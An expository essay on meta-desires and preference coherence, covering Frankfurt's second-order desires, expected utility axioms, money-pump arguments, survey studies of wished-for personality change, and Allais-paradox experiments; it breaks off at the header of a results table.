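# Meta-preferences and the desire to be more coherent: why people's higher-order desires look simpler than their other desires

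## What is a desire about one's own desires, and what would make desires coherent?

A meta-desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as a wish to gain, lose or strengthen a certain desire, or to put one's desires in better order. The usual example is a smoker who wants a cigarette after dinner and also wants not to want cigarettes. Her desire for the cigarette is an object-level desire, meaning a desire for something other than a desire of her own. Her wish to lose that desire is a meta-desire. Philosophers more often speak of first-order and second-order (or higher-order) desires, and since the 1970s they and economists have used the distinction to think about free will, self-control and rational choice. The distinction also raises the question of why people want many things that fit together badly, yet often give a description of the desires they would like to have that sounds short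 and orderly.

### Wanting to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the standard analysis in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, reprinted in Watson's collection *Free Will* (1982). He defined a first-order desire as a desire to do or not to do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have or not to have some first-order desire. Frankfurt thought that many animals have first-order desires but that only humans seem to form second-order ones.

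A person can want to want something without wanting it. Frankfurt imagined a physician who treats drug addicts and believes he would help them better if he knew what their craving was like. The physician wants to want the drug but does not want to take it, and he may prudently make sure that he could not take it even if the craving came. The Stanford Humanities Center's *Preferences among preferences* reads Odysseus similarly. Tied to the mast, he wants to feel the full pull of the Sirens' song, and to feel it thwarted, without giving in to it.

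The smoker wants more than this, because she already has some desire to abstain and wants to act on it. Frankfurt used the word "will" for the desire that moves a person to act, and he called wanting a particular desire to be one's will a second-order volition. His example is a man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him. This man must already want to concentrate, but he may not act on that desire when he sits down at his desk.

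An agent without second-order volitions is, in Frankfurt's vocabulary, a wanton. He explained the idea with two addicts who have the same physical condition and who both always give in. The unwilling addict wants the drug, wants to refrain, and wants the desire to refrain to prevail. He can therefore say, oddly but intelligibly, that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. The wanton addict may have the same two first-order desires in the same conflict, but he has no stake in which of them wins. He need not be stupid or impulsive. He can reason at length about how to get what he wants, and the one thing he never considers is whether his desires are worth having. (Whether the unwilling addict's volition has any authority over his craving is a further matter, and philosophers dispute it.)

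Desires take one object at a time, while preferences compare. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, draw the line there and use the term meta-preferences for people's preferences over their own preferences. The comparative version goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose "Preference among Preferences" appeared in The Journal of Philosophy (1974). Let X ≻ Y mean that a person prefers X to Y. The smoker's object-level preference is

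smoke ≻ abstain.

Jeffrey allowed whole preferences to stand on either side of the preference relation, so that her meta-preference becomes

(abstain ≻ smoke) ≻ (smoke ≻ abstain).

In words, she would rather be someone who prefers abstaining.

The economist Amartya Sen proposed a similar structure in *Rational Fools* (1977). He objected that economists assign each person a single preference ordering and expect it to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, summarise her idea of what she ought to do, and describe what she actually chooses. He wrote that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool" (quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). His alternative was to rank several orderings of the same options. The smoker might have one complete ordering of her options by taste, with the evening cigarette near the top, and another by what she thinks best for her,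 with the cigarette near the bottom. She can then rank these two orderings against each other. Sen's approach compares entire orderings rather than the single preferences that Jeffrey's notation picks out, so it suits a person who wants her priorities as a whole to be different.

### Content and structure

Most everyday meta-desires concern the content of one's desires, meaning which things one wants. The economics paper *Preference over preferences* gives the examples of wishing to prefer exercise to indulgent eating and to enjoy coffee more than alcohol. People can also wish to keep the tastes they have. *Bad Coffee and the Meaning of Rationality* describes a man who wanted to go on not knowing what good coffee was. A person who takes three lumps of sugar in her cup and wishes she preferred one also has a meta-desire about content.

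Other meta-desires concern structure. Someone may want her desires to be more consistent, or to match what she earlier planned to want. These meta-desires aren't about particular things like cigarettes or sugar. A smoker who wishes she didn't like tobacco could satisfy them equally well by losing her taste for it or by ceasing to mind the taste. She needs a meta-desire about content to choose between the two.

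Franklin and colleagues describe the structural wish in ethics, where people seem to want consistency even though they resolve clashes between their preferences inconsistently, depending on the circumstances, the social setting and how someone presents the issue. Franklin and colleagues suggest counting this desire as a third-order preference, because preferences about which desire should win a conflict are already second-order. The number of levels matters little here, since a desire for consistency is a desire about one's own desires however the levels are counted.

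### The formal meaning of coherence

In the strict sense used by decision theorists, a person's preferences are coherent when a single utility function can represent them. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome so that the person prefers the outcome with the higher number or, when outcomes are uncertain, the option with the higher expected number.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, states the idea precisely. A final outcome is a description of the world that captures everything the person cares about. A prospect is a probability distribution over such outcomes, for example a 60% chance of a dry picnic and a 40% chance of a wet one. Write X ≽ Y when the person likes X at least as much as Y, u(o) for the utility of outcome o, and p_X(o) for the probability of o in prospect X. Expected utility theory then holds that there is a function u such that, for all prospects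 X and Y,

X ≽ Y if and only if Σ u(o)·p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o)·p_Y(o).

Such a function exists if the preferences meet four conditions, or axioms. In their usual form they are:

1. Completeness: for any two prospects, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. If both hold, the person is indifferent. She is never simply without a view.
2. Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
3. Independence: if X ≻ Y, then mixing both with the same third prospect leaves the order as it was. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.
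4. Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some lottery between X and Z is better than Y and some other lottery between X and Z is worse than Y. No outcome is so good or so bad that the slightest chance of it swamps everything else.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the original version of this result in the 1940s. For prospects with finitely many outcomes, a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if that person maximises expected utility. Theorists call this a representation theorem because it shows when numbers can represent preferences.

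To see where the numbers come from, suppose a woman prefers a concert to a film and a film to an evening at home. We give the concert utility 1 and the evening at home utility 0. We then offer her a lottery between the concert and home, and raise the chance of the concert until she is indifferent between the lottery and the film. If that happens at 70%, the film has utility 0.7. We can now predict that she will choose the film over an even chance of the concert or home, which has an expected utility of 0.5. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero and the size of the degree on a thermometer, but any other choice would give the same ratios between differences in utility.

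Coherence doesn't restrict what a person can want. Someone whose sole aim is to smoke as many cigarettes as possible can be coherent, and so can a wanton, who has no meta-desires. The unhappy smoker doesn't violate any of the four axioms just by wishing she had other desires. Her object-level ranking compares smoking with abstaining, while her meta-ranking compares two states of her own mind. Unless a further assumption links the two rankings, both can be coherent while she remains miserable about the mismatch between them.

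Completeness is the axiom that fits ordinary life least well. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a person who knows which of five objects she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four to choose one. In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) pointed out that things from different categories, such as the Venus de Milo and *Don Giovanni*, may not be comparable. They answered that the axiom applies only within a given set of alternatives, which can be limited to things the person is able to compare. This preserves the axiom for small problems but doesn't guarantee a single ranking of everything a person cares about.

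### The money pump

The best-known argument for satisfying the axioms is that people who violate them can lose money for nothing. In Gustafsson's example, a coffee drinker compares cup A with one lump of sugar, cup B with two and cup C with three. She cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and when she cannot taste a difference she prefers less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three. So her preferences are circular, because she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

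Suppose she would pay a dollar to trade a cup for one she prefers, and that she starts with A. A trader offers her C in exchange for A and a dollar, and she agrees, because she prefers C to A. He then offers B for C and a dollar, and finally A for B and a dollar, and she agrees both times. She now has the cup she started with and three dollars less, and the trader can begin again.

Davidson and colleagues published the first example of this kind and credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. In their example, Mr. S. can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500, or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each time the extra prestige outweighs a small loss of salary. But he prefers assistant to full, because the salary gap between them is large enough to matter. Each preference has a decent reason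 behind it, but together the three form a circle.

Preferences can also run in a circle even when each consideration behind them ranks the options consistently. Gustafsson mentions a person who judges options on three criteria and prefers whichever option wins on at least two. Such a person might rank three flats, from best to worst, as A, B, C on rent; B, C, A on size; and C, A, B on location. She would then prefer A to B because of rent and location, B to C because of rent and size, and C to A because of size and location. The same could happen in a person with several drives if she settled her choices by something like a majority vote among them.

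Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, observes that the classic money pump argument covers only cycles of strict preference, although transitivity can fail in other ways. He adds that critics have disputed both that cyclic preferences lead to exploitation and that exploitation implies irrationality.

Foresight is one reason to doubt the step to exploitation. If the coffee drinker knows that all three offers are coming, she can reason backwards from the last one. She would accept the last trade if she got that far, so accepting the second would leave her with A and three dollars less. She prefers to keep C, having paid only one dollar, so she refuses the second trade. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard pump, but he constructs other sequences of offers that exploit a person who looks ahead. He finds compelling arguments of this type for completeness, transitivity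 and independence, but only something close to one for continuity.

The representation theorem and the money-pump arguments also support different claims, though they are easily confused. The theorem establishes what follows from the axioms. *There are no coherence theorems* stresses that it does not refer to exploitation or to dominated strategies (plans that leave a person worse off than another plan open to her). Any claim that people end up worse off for violating the axioms has to rest on the money-pump arguments, taken one axiom at a time.

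### Coherence and keeping to a plan

When people say they wish they were more consistent, they often mean planning consistency, which is doing later what one earlier intended to do, rather than coherence. Suppose a man sets his alarm for six, intending to run, but at six he prefers to stay in bed and does. He lacks planning consistency, but his preferences may still be coherent at each time. At ten in the evening he had a complete and transitive ranking with the run above the lie-in, and at six in the morning he has another with the lie-in on top.

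Davidson and colleagues considered preferences that shift in this way and proposed treating the same thing at two times as two different alternatives, which removes the apparent violation of transitivity. But they noted that Mr. S. makes his choices one after another, so each might reflect a rational ranking that he holds only at that moment. Observers who equate preferences with single choices could therefore never show that anyone's preferences are cyclic. Partly for that reason, Davidson and colleagues found it more plausible to treat preferences as dispositions that last over a period, with choices as evidence for them. They would withdraw the verdict of irrationality if Mr. S. turned out to have changed his mind halfway through.

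Changes of preference are common, and many are harmless. Strohmaier and Messerli begin their book on the subject with a child who wanted to be a firefighter and now prefers to work as a tax accountant. This person's preferences can be coherent at both ages. Other changes are harmful. If the runner pays a dollar at night to book a morning class and another dollar at six to cancel it, he loses two dollars without violating an axiom at either moment. Odysseus foresaw a change of this kind and had his sailors bind him. This secured the outcome he had planned but did not stop his preferences from changing.

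A person can also have planning consistency without coherence. Suppose Mr. S. decides in advance to take the associate professorship and refuses to discuss the matter again. He does what he intended and keeps his money, but his preferences are still circular, and he still prefers the full professorship to the job he chose. Decision theorists call this resolute choice, and some offer it as a way out of the money pump. Gustafsson argues that it has problems once its defenders spell it out in detail. Even if he is wrong, resolute choice doesn't make Mr. S.'s preferences coherent.

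So a person can want to stick to her plans without wanting anything the four axioms describe, and evidence that she has the first desire is weak evidence that she has the second.

### Three senses of "simple"

The claim that meta-desires are simpler than object-level desires is also ambiguous. It could mean that they come from fewer sources (for instance, one drive rather than many), that they are shorter to describe, or that they contain fewer conflicts.

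Desires can have some of these properties without the others. If a record collector ranks four hundred records purely by how much pleasure each gives him, his ranking has a single source and no conflicts, but describing it may take four hundred lines. The coffee drinker's rule (less sugar, unless she can taste the difference) is short, but it makes her preferences circular. A student who wants only approval has one source of motivation, but she has plenty of conflict if her parents admire doctors and her friends admire musicians. A wish to be fit can be short to describe and free of conflict even if it comes from vanity, fear of illness and a liking for the open air.

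Desires can conflict without being incoherent. A person may want both cake and a smaller waist, but if she trades them off at a steady rate, one utility function can represent her choices. Her desires are incoherent when no single set of trade-offs fits all her choices.

A woman may want a cigarette, a nap, a promotion and an evening with friends, all within an hour and in no stable order. Asked what she would like to want, she may say only that she would like to be healthier and to stick to her plans. These wishes about her own desires, or meta-desires, look much tidier than the desires themselves. In 2023 the researcher Steven Byrnes proposed that meta-desires are simpler because they come mostly from the drive for status or approval. But people mostly notice that their meta-desires are brief and seem free of conflict, and having few sources guarantees neither. His proposal still has to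 explain how one source would produce a tidy result. Competing explanations do not start from sources at all.

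## Do people want to be more planned and consistent than they are?

Beren Millidge, a researcher with a background in neuroscience and machine learning, wrote in a 2023 essay on human values that many people, when asked, would like explicit planning to govern more of what they do, and instinct and habit less. He concluded that people seem to want to be more coherent than they are. He offered this in passing as circumstantial evidence that a mind that plans only some of the time might, on reflection, choose to plan more. He gave no data for it, and he treated the wish for plans to prevail over habits as a wish for coherence, when it is a wish for planning consistency.

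Psychologists have measured which personality traits people would like to change, when they wish for more self-control, and how much they value consistency. None of these studies was designed to test Millidge's claim, and each measure only partly matches it.

### Which traits people want to change

Most research on the subject uses the Big Five, a set of broad personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, emotional stability, openness to experience and conscientiousness. The most relevant here is conscientiousness, which covers being productive, responsible and organised. A person who wants more of it wants something close to what Millidge described.

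Hudson and Roberts (2014), in *Goals to change personality traits*, adapted a standard Big Five questionnaire to ask people whether they wanted more or less of each trait. Depending on the trait, between 87% and 97% of their American participants wanted more of it. Later summaries differ on which trait had the lowest share (extraversion in the one Good Medicine (2015) quotes, agreeableness in another), but they all put conscientiousness at 95% or higher. Hudson and Roberts also had people keep daily diaries. Those who wanted more of a trait tended to show less of it in their daily behaviour, so the gap between what they wanted and what they did wasn't only an artifact of the questionnaire.

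Older adults have these wishes too. In *Do People's Desires to Change Their Personality Traits Vary With Age?*, Hudson and Fraley (2016) surveyed 6,800 adults aged 18 to 70. At every age, at least 78% wanted more of each trait, though older people wanted slightly smaller changes.

The results differ when people have to name the change they want themselves. Baranski, Gardiner and colleagues (2021), in *Who in the World Is Trying to Change Their Personality Traits?*, asked 13,278 students in 56 countries and regions whether they were currently trying to change part of their personality. About 60% said yes, ranging from 21% in Kenya to 82% in Thailand. Those who said yes described the change in their own words, and three research assistants categorized the first thing each student named. About 30% of the answers were wishes for more emotional stability, 20% for more conscientiousness, 16% for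 more extraversion and 14% for more agreeableness. Over half of the conscientiousness answers were about being more productive, such as by procrastinating less.

If 60% of students are trying to change and a fifth of those name conscientiousness, then about 12% of all the students gave it as their answer, far below 95%. Some of the difference comes from counting only the first answer, since a student who wrote "shyness" and then "time management" was counted only under extraversion. Some must also come from people who want to change but aren't working on it. But the form of the question probably matters too, and openness is the clearest sign of this. On questionnaires with rating scales, about 85–95% of people say they want more of each Big Five trait, including openness (Hudson and colleagues, 2018). When Baranski and colleagues let students answer in their own words, fewer than 2% of the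 answers were about becoming more open. Many people apparently say they want an improvement when a questionnaire lists it, even though they wouldn't have thought of it themselves.

In *Exploring Characteristics and Predictors Associated with Lack of Desire*, Ackerman (2025) also points out that the share of people who say they want to change their personality depends on how the question is worded. Hudson and Roberts asked about desires and got 87–97%, while another group of researchers asked students in Iran, China and Britain about goals and got 56–72%. In Ackerman's own pilot study, only 32% of participants reported that they would change their personality. The samples differ too, so wording may not explain the whole drop. But in the main study, Ackerman asked both kinds of question and again found that the share depended on whether the question was about desires or goals, and whether it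 concerned personality in general or particular traits. Some participants wanted no change on any trait, mostly because they were content with themselves.

Estimates vary even when researchers ask the same question. In earlier American samples, Baranski's group found that 67.5% of people were trying to change something about their personality, but in the 2021 study just under half of the American students were.

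A wish to change a trait is also not always a meta-desire. One student in the 2021 study wanted "motivation to study", which is a wish to want something. Another complained of being careless in time management, but he might be happy with his desires and need only a better way to plan his time. Nobody in these studies asked for transitive preferences, which even a very conscientious person may lack.

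The evidence supports a modest version of Millidge's remark. Nearly everyone says, when asked, that they would like to be more conscientious, and a minority are trying to be. These surveys cannot show whether people also want coherence in the formal sense.

### Wanting self-control

The desire for self-control is closer to a pure meta-desire, because a person exercises self-control by acting on one of her desires against another. Wanting self-control doesn't specify which desires she should act on, so it is a desire about how her desires are structured.

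Uziel, Baumeister and Alquist (2019), in *Desire for Self-Control Stems from a Duo of Deficiency and Necessity*, ran four studies with 676 participants on when people want more self-control. The desire was stronger in people whose self-control was generally low, and it rose when people worried about meeting their current goals. PsyBlog's *The Reason Self-Control Is So Hard To Boost* compares this to wishing to be stronger when one has to lift something heavy. If that is right, at least part of the desire for self-control comes from whatever goal the person has at the moment. A student may want it badly in the week before an exam and hardly think of it in July. This makes the desire less settled than people suggest when they describe the person they would like to be.

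Wanting self-control may also make it harder to exert. In *The Self-Control Irony*, Uziel and Baumeister (2017) expected that during a demanding task the desire would draw people's attention to the gap between their goals and what they felt able to do. According to J-Wire's *More self-control could hinder our efforts to exert self-control*, people who wanted more self-control exerted less of it in demanding settings, and the effect did not depend on how much they actually had. Medical Xpress (2017) quotes Uziel as explaining that pressing people to want self-control can undermine their confidence that they have the resources for it. He adds that the wish can help when it serves a long process of self-improvement.

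If Uziel and Baumeister are right, a man who keeps wishing for discipline and keeps giving in to temptation may give in partly because he wants discipline so much. His giving in would not show that the wish is insincere.

Researchers disagree about whether wishes to change one's traits have any effect over longer periods. In *Volitional personality trait change*, Hudson and Fraley (2015) followed people through two 16-week experiments. Participants who wanted more of a trait at the start tended to report more of it later, along with more of the associated behaviour. Baranski, by contrast, returned to one group of students after six months and to a sample of the general public after a year. Most had wanted more extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability, but according to the University of Arizona's *Want to Change Your Personality?*, their wishes did not predict any change in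 the desired direction, and some people had changed in the opposite direction. The Psychologist pointed out that Hudson and Fraley relied on students' descriptions of themselves, and that something else, such as peer pressure, could have produced both the wish and the reported change. The studies also differ in length and in how closely the researchers followed people, so they may not contradict each other.

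### Valuing consistency

Robert Cialdini, Melanie Trost and Jason Newsom published the Preference for Consistency scale in 1995. It measures how much a person values being stable, predictable and reliable. *A validation study of the preference for consistency scale* (Nail and colleagues, 2001) describes this as a value that *some* people hold. A few of the scale's items concern appearing consistent to others, and Cialdini stresses that people keep public promises for the sake of their reputation (W. P. Carey School of Business, *The gentle science of persuasion, part four*, 2007).

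How strongly people prefer consistency predicts how they respond to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a salesperson or fundraiser asks for something small and then for something larger. After agreeing once, many people agree again, and this effect is stronger among those who strongly prefer consistency. *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No* (Guadagno, Asher and colleagues, 2001) tested the technique on samples of 102 and 178 people and found that agreeing to the small request could make people who scored low on preference for consistency less willing to grant the large one.

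That counts against any claim that people in general want to be more consistent. Some seem indifferent to consistency, and some seem to prefer change. The scale also can't show that high scorers want to be *more* consistent than they are. A woman who has always kept her promises may value consistency highly and see no room for improvement. Being consistent with one's past acts is also, again, closer to planning consistency than to coherence.

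### Are the wishes simpler?

"Simple" can mean short to describe, having few sources, or having few conflicts. The survey data are better evidence about the first sense than about the other two.

People tend to give the same few answers. In the 2021 study, wishes for more emotional stability, conscientiousness, extraversion or agreeableness made up about 79% of everything the students wrote. Wishes to have less of any of the five traits were rare, with each kind making up under 2% of the total.

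Part of this tidiness comes from the coders, though, who put each answer into one of twelve categories of trait change if they could. "More emotional stability" covers students who want to worry less, students who want more self-esteem and students who want to stop losing their temper. When Baranski and colleagues split the category into anxiety, depression and volatility, each made up between a quarter and two fifths of it. Coders could group object-level desires in the same way. Most of what people want in a day would fit under food, rest, company, comfort and entertainment, a list about as short as the list of traits. A fair comparison would require coding both kinds of desire with equally fine categories, and none of these studies did that.

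The shared direction may also arise simply because people mostly want more of the desirable traits they think they lack. The students who named productiveness, for example, tended to rate themselves as less productive, although the correlation was small (r = −0.16, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). Ackerman cites research suggesting that people at the extreme high end of a desirable trait may want less of it. People may therefore have roughly the same target in mind, above average but short of the extreme, and nearly all of them may say "more" because they place themselves below it. If so, the perfectionist who wants to relax and the procrastinator who wants to get going want much the same thing.

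Conflict is harder to assess. Even if ten thousand people all want to be more conscientious, each of them may have wishes that clash. The coders in the 2021 study kept only each person's first wish, so their figures can't be used to detect conflict within one person. But two students' answers suggest how it might arise. One wanted to put other people first, and another felt weak and incapable of saying no. A single person could easily feel both. Her wishes to be kinder and more assertive would seem compatible in general terms, but she would discover the conflict when a colleague asked her to take over his Saturday shift.

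There is at least a baseline for object-level desires. Roy Baumeister explained in The Psychologist that he, Wilhelm Hofmann and Kathleen Vohs had 200 people wear beepers for a week and asked them at random moments whether they felt a desire and whether they were trying to resist it. According to In-Mind's *Yielding to temptation*, people feel some desire for about half of their waking time, and about a third of these desires conflict with their other goals. That would mean people have a conflicting desire roughly one-sixth of the time they are awake. A comparable study of meta-desires would have to ask at each beep whether the person wished to be rid of a desire or to have another, and whether two such wishes conflicted. A single questionnaire about what people would like to be like is bound to show less conflict, because they answer it at a desk, away from the cigarette or the Saturday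 shift.

People give varied reasons for wanting to change. Ackerman's participants who wanted to change mentioned low self-esteem, unhappiness and dissatisfaction with life. Earlier theorists whom Ackerman reviews distinguish people who want a trait for its own sake from people who want it for what it brings, such as a student who wants to be more conscientious to get better grades. Uziel and colleagues trace the desire for self-control to a shortage of it and to the demands of current goals. This variety doesn't show that the desires have many underlying sources, because people may not know why they want what they want, and low self-esteem could itself reflect a lack of approval. But the data don't point to a single source either.

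### Wanting to plan less, and wanting on conditions

A few people want the opposite of what Millidge described. Among the students who wanted to be less conscientious, one wanted to change their "constant planning", another wanted to be less of a perfectionist, and a third was tired of overanalysing things and wanting to control everything. One had studied so much that there was no time for anything else. A student outside this group wrote, "I want to be more emotional." These seem to be sincere wishes about their own desires and habits. Such wishes are rare, but the method may make them look rarer than they are, because a student who is struggling with coursework will probably mention that before any wish to be more spontaneous.

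Stuart Armstrong's *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* discusses someone who prefers apples during the week and oranges at the weekend, or who wants an orange only because he has eaten apples all week. He may also have a meta-preference for following his different tastes at different times, or for variety in general. A commenter suggested that many people have a stronger meta-preference, to be free to follow whims they can't explain, and suspected that much of the real inconsistency in human desires is among meta-preferences.

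A taste for variety needn't be incoherent, because "an orange after a week of apples" and "an orange after a week of oranges" can count as different outcomes. But someone with this taste gives up planning consistency, since he won't promise on Monday what he will eat on Saturday. The wish to follow one's whims is stranger, because it is orderly and simple to state, yet it preserves any disorder among the desires it is about.

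Many meta-desires also come with conditions that people leave out when they state them briefly. In *Conditional meta-preferences* Armstrong gives the example of a person who would want to believe a philosophical position if someone brought her a very convincing argument for it. She might equally want to stop believing in a cause if acting on it led to disasters. So her meta-preference is better written as a rule with two branches:

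- if the argument is good, (believe ≻ not believe) ≻ (not believe ≻ believe);
- if it is not, the reverse.

Each additional yes-or-no fact that matters can double the number of cases to cover, so three facts may produce eight cases and ten may produce over a thousand. In practice, many cases will share an answer. Still, a meta-desire that sounds as simple as "I want to be more generous" may have many exceptions (unless the money goes to my brother, unless we can't pay the rent), and an interviewer who doesn't ask about them won't hear them.

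Armstrong notes that whether to call a preference conditional is often a matter of taste. Someone can say "I love chocolate", which has no condition, or say "I love delicious things" and discover that chocolate is delicious. These amount to much the same preference, but the second makes the love of chocolate depend on a fact. A person can also replace the conditions in a meta-desire with a general phrase such as "I want to believe what is true". The phrase is short because it doesn't list the beliefs she will end up with, which depend on the facts. People can state object-level desires this way too ("I want whatever would be nicest"), which is another reason to distrust comparisons based on how briefly people can state what they want.

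Armstrong imagines someone with an unflattering conditional wish. He would want to keep believing X even against strong evidence, but would want to drop it if most of his social group turned against it. This person's rule depends only on his group's opinion, so it is simpler than the rule of someone who weighs both arguments and friendships. It could also make him change his mind every time his friends did.

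### Do people report only the presentable wishes?

Few people would tell a researcher that they want to care less about their ageing parents, even if it were true. If people keep such wishes to themselves, the wishes they report will look orderly and high-minded, whatever else they may want for themselves.

The wishes in these studies are overwhelmingly for traits that other people admire, so social desirability is a serious concern. Baranski and colleagues warn that rating scales may lead people to endorse socially desirable changes they aren't making any concerted effort to bring about, which is partly why they used open questions. But open questions don't remove the problem. Local faculty members recruited the students, some of whom took part for course credit, and in that setting it is natural to write that you are trying to procrastinate less.

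Some evidence suggests that people who say they want to change are not merely reciting what society admires. Students who named a change they were trying to make had to admit a fault, and they admitted to gossiping, selfishness, egocentricity and too much pride. One wanted to impose his views more at work, which few people would say to make a good impression. Their wishes were also somewhat related to the traits they thought they lacked, whereas people who were only reciting would presumably all give the same list. Ackerman also asked people who knew the participants whether the participants should change and whether they wanted to. These answers were associated with much the same characteristics as the participants' own, so the associations are less likely to be an artefact of how people describe themselves. But friends and relatives admire the same traits as everyone else and may have assumed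 that anyone would want them.

Approval could lead people to hide some of their meta-desires, making what they report tidier than what they want. Or it could shape the meta-desires themselves, so that a man might never wish to care less about his parents because it is a wish he would never think of confessing. The status account depends on the second possibility. A survey that asks people what they want, when someone will read their answers, would give much the same results either way.

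## Do people correct incoherent choices when they are shown them?

People can say they want to be more consistent without giving anything up. A stronger test is to show someone that one of her choices breaks a principle she accepts, such as transitivity, and ask which of the two she wants to keep. If she changes the choice, she seems to want coherence in the formal sense more than she wanted the option she first picked. If she gives up the principle, her approval of it was weak. Most experiments of this kind use gambles for money because researchers can easily check whether such choices break an axiom.

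### The Allais paradox

The economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous example in the early 1950s. A person first chooses between

- A: $1 million for certain; and
- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

She then chooses between

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million and an 89% chance of nothing; and
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million and a 90% chance of nothing.

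Many people choose A and D, and both choices are easy to defend. A million dollars would change most people's lives, so even a 1% risk of missing it seems too high. In the second choice, they will probably get nothing either way, so a drop from 11% to 10% in the chance of winning seems worth accepting for a prize that is four million dollars larger.

No utility function over amounts of money fits both choices. Write u(5) for the utility of $5 million, u(1) for that of $1 million and u(0) for that of nothing. If she prefers A to B, then

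u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.89·u(1) + 0.01·u(0),

and subtracting 0.89·u(1) from both sides gives

0.11·u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0).

If she prefers D to C, then

0.10·u(5) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(1) + 0.89·u(0),

and subtracting 0.89·u(0) from both sides gives

0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(1).

The two results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are.

The axiom she has broken is independence. To see this, imagine that she draws one of a hundred numbered tickets:

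| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so according to independence they should not affect either choice. On tickets 1 to 11, A is identical to C, and B is identical to D. Someone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

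The statistician Leonard Savage built a theory of rational choice on a version of this axiom, the sure-thing principle. When Allais put a problem of this kind to him in Paris in 1952, Savage himself made the common pair of choices. On reflection he reversed one of them and wrote that he had "corrected an error" (quoted in Nielsen and Rehbeck, *When Choices Are Mistakes*, 2022).

Allais saw no error to correct. One defense of the common choices appeals to regret. A woman who takes B and draws ticket 1 knows that she gave up a certain million, but if she takes D and wins nothing, she would most likely have won nothing with C too. If she counts the regret as part of the outcome, the two "nothings" are different outcomes, and a utility function can fit both her choices. But redefining outcomes this way can make almost any choices coherent, so experimenters usually count only the money. The paradox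 alone doesn't settle who was right. *On rereading Savage* (2021) uses it to show what the axioms imply, not as a reason to dismiss them.

### Arguing with people about their choices

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) describes how many experiments from the mid-1960s onwards challenged expected utility theory as an account of how people choose. A few experimenters also asked people what they thought of their own violations of the theory.

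*Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates* (1968) reports a study in which Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business executives decisions that tempt people to violate the axioms, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude from this and similar experiments that people often revise their choices to fit the axioms. But an executive who changes his mind while talking to an expert may have seen a mistake, or he may only be agreeing with the expert. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) also faults the early studies for small samples, weak or missing incentives, and revisions that the experimenters largely guided.

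In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave subjects a version of Allais's problem. Those who broke the axiom then read an argument for obeying it, and those who obeyed it read Allais's case for breaking it. When everyone chose again, violating the axiom was still the most common pattern. This result became well known, although the study had only 29 subjects, who chose between imaginary sums.

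Economists in Germany later repeated the test with 147 subjects and paid them according to their choices. The share who broke the axiom was about 40% both before and after reading an argument, but many individuals switched. Of the 60 who broke the axiom at first, 32 obeyed it after reading Savage's side. Of the 87 who obeyed it at first, 31 made the Allais choices after reading Allais's side.

The kind of violation changed too. At first, about as many people broke the axiom in the opposite direction (B with C) as in Allais's direction (A with D). Afterwards, 50 subjects made Allais's choices and only 11 the opposite ones. Nobody had offered them an argument for B with C, and it is hard to think of one. These subjects seem to have given up violations they couldn't defend and kept, or even adopted, ones they had a reason for.

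### Showing people the conflict

People can also see that their choices conflict without hearing anyone argue for an axiom. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) examined the choices people make without help, which may reflect mistakes. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investment decisions for retirement. Some questions presented the same decision in different ways, so anyone who followed the axioms would answer them alike. The students then saw where their answers clashed and could reconsider. On average, the revised choices were more consistent with almost all the axioms.

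The students never saw the axioms, though, so we can't tell from their revisions whether they wanted to follow one as a general rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore asked people about the rules first. Their 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for lotteries paying between $0 and $30. For each rule, they decided whether to have it applied to lotteries they hadn't seen or to make the choice themselves. Their decision could determine what they earned.

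Nielsen and Rehbeck showed subjects six sensible rules, all of which would be satisfied by anyone who maximised a single utility function that rises with money. They mixed these with six "control" rules that prescribed the opposite, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A", and with six meaningless ones. On average, about 85% of subjects accepted each sensible rule and about 11% accepted each opposite. Sixty percent accepted all six sensible rules.

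The subjects then chose between lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to produce as many violations as possible. People who had accepted a rule were no better at following it than people who had declined it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had declined it, a difference that could easily be chance.

Finally, each subject saw the rules they had accepted beside the choices that broke them. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. The table gives the percentage of violations that ended in each way. (It leaves out a few cases, mostly ones in which people changed their choices but still broke the rule.)

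| Rule | What it requires | Choices changed to fit | Rule dropped | Conflict kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
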